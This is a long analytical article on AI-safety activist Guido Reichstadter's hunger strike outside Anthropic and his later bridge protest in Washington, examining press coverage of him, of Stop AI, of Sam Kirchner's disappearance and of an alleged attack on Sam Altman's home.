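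The argument about self-harm was the most personal. One commenter found the fast closer to delusional self-harm than to legitimate protest, and another wrote that the movement did not need martyrs. Someone replied that risking your own life is very different from risking other people's, and that even a small reduction in the chance of human extinction would be worth one life. Another commenter answered that a firm rule against sacrificing yourself for a cause is wiser than a fresh calculation each time, because so many people have done it uselessly. The calculation is sound if the reduction is real, but the rule has merit because people who feel desperate are bad at estimating the reduction and are usually the least able to check their own estimate.

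Critics also worried that others would copy him. One reported a forum post about the fast to the moderators, arguing that publicity would encourage more people to harm themselves for attention. Trazzi said he would not have been outside DeepMind without Reichstadter's example, but he saw this influence as a point in the fast's favor.

### What the fast achieved

Reichstadter's example spread to a few other people. A second man flew from Amsterdam to join Trazzi in London. An activist in India fasted on a livestream to call for a treaty between the United States and China, and said the purpose was to get attention. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, joined Reichstadter in San Francisco one Friday and said she might begin a hunger strike too. She had become worried about AI only about three months earlier, after meeting him and other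 activists at a protest over immigration policy. Her concerns were jobs, privacy and the energy that data centers use, so he had recruited her without necessarily passing on his main reason for wanting to stop AI.

The coverage was wider than the skeptics expected. Trazzi counted two Business Insider articles and three interviews within his first days, and The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News followed. He later released a 22-minute documentary about the London protest and offered it as his answer to the critic who had called the fasts useless. He said DeepMind employees had supported the protest internally.

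This is a fair answer to the prediction that nobody would notice, but a weaker one to the complaint about leverage. Neither company changed its policy in response, and sympathetic employees may have been worried before Trazzi arrived, as the critic had pointed out during the fast. The documentary is also Trazzi's account of his own protest, and he had said early on that he believed it was doing good.

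Reichstadter's fast failed to achieve what he had asked for, ending with no halt, no meeting and no public reply from Anthropic. He had told Business Insider that he would stay until the company addressed his concerns, according to midian182's TechSpot article *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*. Anthropic proposed coordinated slowdowns the next year, but there is no good evidence that the fast influenced those proposals.

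### "Doing what's right is the success"

Reichstadter began the bridge occupation with an even bigger aim, telling Fox News that he planned to stay "until the war is ended". By Sunday evening, two days later, the war was still going on and he was preparing to come down. In a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Protester who has been on Frederick Douglass bridge for four days* (2026), he now described his purpose as having been "to fulfill my duty to the truth" by calling on Americans to use "collective nonviolent action and non-cooperation with evil".

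The following week, Amy Goodman of Democracy Now! asked him whether the protest had been a success, and he said it absolutely had. "Doing what's right is the success," he told her, adding that even trying to do it counted.

Conscience had been part of his reasoning all along. On the sixteenth day of the fast, he said that he could not live with himself if he let society "sleepwalk into disaster". He had also refused to go to Iraq in 2003 because he did not want to take part in something wrong, and he told Goodman that he went up on the bridge to make the same kind of refusal.

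Occupying a bridge is different from refusing an order, though, because a Marine who refuses to deploy has kept out of the war whatever happens next. Reichstadter was not fighting in Iran or building AI, so he could reduce the harm only by influencing other people, and whether he did so has to be judged by results. If trying is enough, a fast, a blockade and a letter to Congress all succeed equally, and he has no way to choose among them. The Democracy Now! interview gives some support to the critic who thought he was fasting because it felt proper.

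In Reichstadter's view, one person's protest succeeds if it gives others the courage to join in. In a post from the bridge that Goodman read out, he wrote that "one man on a bridge is relatively powerless", but that people acting together could bring down the government and end its wars by withdrawing their obedience and support. He hoped the occupation would be "fuel for greater commitment and action", according to TRT World's *Anti-war activist arrested after six days on top of 168’ bridge* (2026). He told Goodman that hundreds of people had sent him messages, and told Washingtonian that encouraging them was "the point".

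Reichstadter aimed the fast at a company and the bridge protest at the public, but in both cases he wanted people to stop cooperating. His opening statement outside Anthropic addressed its employees as well as its managers and directors. For AI, employees may be the better audience, because a few thousand skilled researchers could slow a frontier company by leaving, while millions of people who never worked there have much less cooperation to withdraw. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was this kind of withdrawal, though nothing connects it to Reichstadter.

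It is less clear how carefully he planned the occupation. Washingtonian describes the climb as unpremeditated, an emotional reaction to the Sanders event on AI. Yet he took a tent and a banner, and explained his reasons to a journalist before climbing. He said by phone from the bridge that he had known he "had to do something" since a strike on an Iranian school at the start of the war. Perhaps he had long meant to do something and chose the bridge on impulse.

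He told Goodman that everyone has to decide to do what is right and accept the consequences. Martin Luther King Jr. similarly wrote in his letter from Birmingham jail that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so openly and be willing to accept the penalty. Reichstadter protested openly and expected arrest each time. But he missed a court date in San Francisco and laughed about it, though he planned to deal with the warrants.

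Reichstadter told Washingtonian that "the war is still going on" and that AI was "still full speed ahead". He planned to move to the Washington area permanently, and said the next step was "organizing actual mass action".

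## How journalists portrayed Reichstadter and Stop AI

Most reporters who interviewed Reichstadter wrote about him sympathetically, letting him talk and rarely pressing him on whether he was right about AI. They were less careful in describing what he wanted to ban and whether he still belonged to Stop AI. Coverage of the group turned much darker in November 2025, when Sam Kirchner disappeared and OpenAI locked down its offices.

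### The fast

Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) opens with the writer describing "the desperation of those trying to stop it", though Reichstadter said by phone that he was "feeling good" after a week without food. The rest is a straightforward news report. It includes a remark missing from most other coverage, that he thought "great things could be done with very limited systems" that did not carry the same risks.

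Reichstadter does not oppose all AI, though many labels suggest he does. Futurism called him an "Anti-AI Activist" in its headline on day three and, more accurately, an "Anti-AGI Protester" on day nine. City Journal later wrote that Stop AI wanted a permanent ban on developing artificial intelligence, and Fox 5 DC's *Protester remains on Frederick Douglass Bridge Tuesday as delays continue* describes his demand as a global ban on it. Both descriptions are too broad, because he and the group want to ban AGI and superintelligence. But the group's name could also suggest a ban on all AI, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that Reichstadter himself, speaking from the bridge, urged people to "stop AI."

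The Telegraph ran a ruder headline, "Anti-AI Doom Prophets Launch Hunger Strike Outside Google", quoted in ArnoldIT's *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025). The headline made the protesters sound like cranks, but in the article Matthew Field wrote that technology leaders, including DeepMind's own chief executive, had repeatedly warned that powerful AI could be dangerous.

Joe Wilkins of Futurism sided with Reichstadter but doubted his premise, reporting that AGI was probably decades away. He then quoted Kim Crawley, founder of a separate group called StopGenAI, who said that technology billionaires wanted to "eliminate paying humans for our thinking labor". Wilkins called this threat "existential" too, but he meant poverty, and a reader could easily have finished the article thinking that Reichstadter was fasting over jobs.

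Six days later, Wilkins interviewed Reichstadter and aimed most of his skepticism at Anthropic. He mocked Amodei's "adult-in-the-room schtick" and pointed out that the company had just raised $13 billion while one of its founders was predicting AGI as early as 2027 or 2028. Wilkins seems to have liked Reichstadter partly because they distrusted the same companies. Their agreement was awkward, since there is little reason to go on hunger strike over AGI if it is mostly hype.

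The San Francisco Standard focused more on the people. Its reporters listened to a FaceTime call in which Reichstadter advised Denys Sheremet, who was fasting in London, on nutrition. Reichstadter then told him the story of Sodom, which God agrees to spare if Abraham can find ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. Michaël Trazzi had already ended his own fast on the advice of two doctors after fainting.

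Trazzi asked for a halt if other companies also paused, but Reichstadter set no such condition. In the same article, SF Standard blurred this important difference by writing that Trazzi was making his request "like Reichstadter". The article correctly lists Reichstadter's three demands further down, and none of them includes the condition.

The Epoch Times reporter Lear Zhou explained the danger more fully than most reporters. Zhou cited a report by Anthropic that criminals had used its Claude model in hacking and extortion against 17 organizations, and a 2023 warning by OpenAI that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world". He also quoted the scientist Gary Marcus, who said that AI that could outsmart humans was "not the current state of affairs". The Verge published a long and fairly direct account that included Reichstadter's reply to the claim that AGI is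 inevitable.

The coverage included little of Anthropic's side. The company did not respond to Business Insider in time for its article, and the Standard included one sentence about the company's safety research. Marcus's remarks came from an interview with an engineering magazine, so he was not answering Reichstadter. Readers learned that some experts were worried and others were not, but they did not see anyone argue with Reichstadter.

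### Facts on which the articles disagree

Nearly every report from 2025 and 2026 gives Reichstadter's age as 45, which fits Business Insider's figure of 42 in June 2022. The figure of 56 that has also circulated is almost certainly wrong.

Zhou wrote that Reichstadter moved to San Francisco in 2022 to warn people about AI. Reichstadter told Democracy Now! that he moved in 2024, and Morgan gives the same year. The later date is much more likely, because he went there after meeting Kirchner through Pause AI, which did not exist until May 2023.

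The fast began on September 1, 2025. According to the Standard, Reichstadter ate his last meal, chicken and pasta, the evening before. Zhou's dates are probably all a day late, because he dates the letter to Amodei a day later than the Standard does and describes the ninth day alongside a photograph from September 10.

Other errors are small but show that some of these stories were written quickly. Business Insider says Reichstadter delivered the letter "to Amodei's desk", but the Standard's account, that he gave it to a guard in the lobby, is easier to believe. Business Insider and Wilkins both treat his opening statement as his own post on the forum LessWrong, but the post, *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, appears to be another user's copy. Washingtonian dates his first bridge climb to the leak of the Supreme Court's abortion decision, but he was protesting the ruling itself,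 which came weeks later.

His membership of Stop AI is less clear. Business Insider called him the group's founder in September 2025, as did Democracy Now! the following May. That leaves out the other founders, but it would be accurate to call him a founder even if he had left. Wilkins, however, wrote that Reichstadter was fasting "as part of the activist group StopAI", which was a mistake if Morgan is right that he had left in August.

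Reporters had little reason to suspect a break between Reichstadter and Stop AI. Futurism credited its day-nine photograph to the group, and Reichstadter was still explaining the group's founding principle in interviews.

Morgan says Reichstadter left Stop AI, but the group claimed in an X post, which Goldman quotes, that it had removed him along with Kirchner. It posted this on April 14, 2026, four days after an attack on Sam Altman's home, when it had an obvious reason to distance itself from its past. Both accounts may be partly true. But mentioning the two men together is unfair to Reichstadter, because the group expelled Kirchner over an alleged assault, and Morgan describes nothing like that in Reichstadter's case.

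### Kirchner's disappearance

On Friday, November 21, 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* (Jacobine, 2025) reposted WIRED's report from that day and the statements Stop AI and PauseAI US then made. According to an internal OpenAI message, someone from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Shortly before 11 a.m., someone had called 911 about a man making threats near the offices, and a police radio recording included a claim that he might have bought weapons. Later that day, OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of an active threat.

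WIRED did not name the man, but Stop AI did the next day, when it announced that Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money. The group said that he had also renounced nonviolence, and that the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. Stop AI expelled him, warned the police and contacted security at the major companies. By Friday morning he had disappeared from his home in West Oakland, leaving the door unlocked.

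The lockdown, the expulsion and the disappearance are well established. The assault is an allegation, though a detailed one. Morgan writes that Kirchner hit Matthew Hall, the group's new leader, several times in the head and later apologized. Hall also said that Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner has not been available to give his own account.

The threat to OpenAI is less certain. Goldman reports that people who called the police said Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". But Stop AI said it was unaware of any specific threat, and Morgan attributes the lockdowns to a precautionary call by one of its members. At least some of the alarm therefore came from colleagues' fear of what he might do, which isn't independent evidence that he had threatened anyone.

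Some journalists did not preserve these distinctions. City Journal wrote that Kirchner had attacked a member who would not let him buy a weapon with the group's funds, whereas Stop AI's statement mentioned the weapon only as something the victim feared. City Journal did add that nobody knew whether he was the man in the 911 call. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, called the suspect an "anti-AI diehard" and included the same caveat, but well below a headline that treated the threat as real.

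Two headlines from December framed Kirchner's disappearance very differently. The Atlantic's *The Strange Disappearance of an Anti-AI Activist* (2025) introduces him as a missing man who "wants to save the world from artificial superintelligence". Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run*, which drew on The Atlantic's reporting, describes him as "hiding from police", who had warned that he was armed and dangerous. Nobody knew whether he was hiding. His friends feared for his safety, and Stop AI had said he might be a danger to himself.

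Commentators soon blamed the movement's language. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* argues that the movement's social dynamics can turn an abstract fear of technology into threats against the people building it. ("Doomer" is a mostly mocking word for someone who expects AI to cause catastrophe.) Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, partly agreed. He described the episode as a mental health crisis and asked activists to stop saying that AGI may kill everyone by 2027. He wrote that Kirchner had really believed AI might kill his sister within one to three years.

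Stop AI began to soften its message before the scandal. The group used to carry a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All". Hall, elected that fall, thought that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down", and began to move the group away from talking only about extinction. According to Morgan, Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting in November because he disliked this change, so the softer message may have helped cause the quarrel.

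Afterwards the group went further, ending the year with a "Vigil for Humanity" at San Francisco City Hall, where members prayed for the lives of AI company employees as well as everyone else's. Activists from Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group, began mentoring Stop AI's organizers on how to look after one another. The group's tone did not change at once, though. In November, Wynd Kaufmyn was still telling reporters that extinction could come within one to three years, and Stop AI's statement about Kirchner ended with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One forum user called that line "really inappropriate" on a day when hundreds of people had feared for their safety.

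Reichstadter had been out of the group for about three months, but PauseAI US still named him in its statement on the affair, alongside Kirchner, as one of the two founders whose illegal protests it had refused to allow. PauseAI US also said that it vets protest signs, rejects images of blood and assigns a volunteer to keep the sidewalk clear. The statement described the split accurately, but it brought his nonviolent lawbreaking into a discussion of alleged violence.

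### The attack on Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old, allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's house in San Francisco. He also allegedly tried to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Pause AI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

He had visited both groups' online forums. Pause AI counted 34 messages from him over two years on its public chat server, none with "explicit calls to violence", although one from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after getting a firm yes. Almost anyone can join a public forum, so his presence there is weak evidence against either group.

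Goldman's article for Fortune, published five days after the attack, presents the two groups as "the anti-AI groups facing questions". She reported the accusations without endorsing them and gave both groups a chance to respond. But because it covers the firebombing, Kirchner, the blockades and Reichstadter's fast together, a hurried reader could mistake them all for parts of one campaign.

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who has written a book on anti-technology extremism, warned Goldman that it was "easy to conflate" groups that want to destroy technology violently with those that want regulation or a pause, though he said the distinction was clear. Stop AI fits neither description exactly, since it wants a permanent ban and breaks the law to get it. But the important difference is whether a group is willing to hurt people, and by that measure Stop AI belongs with the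 peaceful groups.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, accepted that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US never advocates violence. But she argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize "young, anxious followers" even when nobody tells them to attack anyone.

That is plausible, and Ellen had a similar worry from inside the movement. But two cases aren't enough to tell how often it happens, and people who believe that AI could kill everyone can hardly keep quiet about it. Ellen's advice to drop the deadlines seems more useful. Activists would lose little by doing so because, as Reichstadter has said, no one can predict when AGI will arrive.

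Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders at the time, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do". Lubrano also thought ignoring such people could make a few of them more extreme. Kirchner's case doesn't fit this view well, because he had a nonviolent group to work in and, if Hall is right, gave up on nonviolence anyway.

### The bridge

Reichstadter climbed the Frederick Douglass bridge three weeks after the attack on Altman's home, but journalists covering the climb showed little of this suspicion. Fox News and Washingtonian did not mention Stop AI in their interviews. Amy Goodman of Democracy Now! called Stop AI "a grassroots movement" and did not bring up Kirchner. The war on Iran drew far more attention away from his warning about AI than the suspicion did.

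ModernAction's *'I Refuse to Be Complicit'*, a roundup of the coverage, lists headlines from Fox News, NBC News and the progressive site Common Dreams, and only Fox's mentions AI. Democracy Now!'s *Protester Remains on D.C. Bridge for Fifth Consecutive Day* (2026) doesn't mention AI at all. Associated Press' *Protester comes down from atop Washington bridge* (2026) is unusual in mentioning AI before it mentions the war.

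| Outlet | Headline or description | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | "protesting Iran war, AI development" | In the headline, after the war |
| Associated Press | "stand against AI and Iran war" | In the headline, before the war |
| Washington Examiner | "anti-Trump protester" | Last of three causes in the text |
| NBC News | "Man climbs D.C. bridge to protest Iran war" | Not in the headline |
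| Common Dreams | "Demanding End to Iran War" | Not in the headline |
| Democracy Now!, May 5 | "to Oppose Iran War" | Not mentioned |

When press reports mentioned AI, they usually only named it as Reichstadter's cause. The Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2026) describes the traffic jams and the tent but not what he thought AI would do. Local outlets were covering a road closure, and WTOP's *Florida man faces charges after ending multiday protest* treats the climb mainly as a police matter.

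Reichstadter was partly responsible for this, because his banner had no words on it and his first post from the bridge put the war first and AI last. He also published a statement asking governments to ban AGI and superintelligence permanently, which The Nuclear Resister's website reproduced, but his calls to end the war and remove the Trump administration were easier to fit into that week's news.

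Fox News gave Reichstadter the most space to explain his views. Its reporter asked about Congress's war powers and whether a nuclear-armed Iran would be a threat, but also wrote that his greatest fear was where AI was heading. Reichstadter said that China or Russia might believe the United States was about to build something that would make their nuclear weapons obsolete, which would give them a reason to stop it "by any means necessary". This argument connects AI to war much better than his brief answer to Goodman, and it doesn't depend on anyone losing control of an AI system.

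On Democracy Now!, Reichstadter spoke only about the war until Goodman asked why he had protested against it when he had come to Washington for a talk on AI. He replied by describing the risk of losing control of advanced systems. When she asked whether the protest was about both issues, he said "absolutely".

Outlets and groups that opposed the war paid less attention to the AI half of his message. Common Dreams (2026) reported that Al Jazeera introduced its interview from the bridge as one with a man protesting the war. Explosive Media, which makes viral videos about the conflict, then honored him in a short Lego animation. Common Dreams' *'The World Is Proud of You, Guido'* calls the video Iranian and Reichstadter an "American Peace Activist". He had told Fox News that Iran's government was autocratic and had committed atrocities against its own people, a view that would have fit awkwardly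 in such a tribute.

Washingtonian interviewed Reichstadter after he came down and called him "Bridge Guy", his nickname online. Its writer, Tristan Espinoza, described him as one of the city's "most surreal viral figures" but said he had not meant the climb as a spectacle. Espinoza named both causes but did not explain why Reichstadter thinks AI could end the world. He did ask how Reichstadter had managed up there, and reported that he lived on dried cranberries and pretzels, used trash bags as a toilet and gladly ate the bologna sandwiches that officers gave him afterwards.
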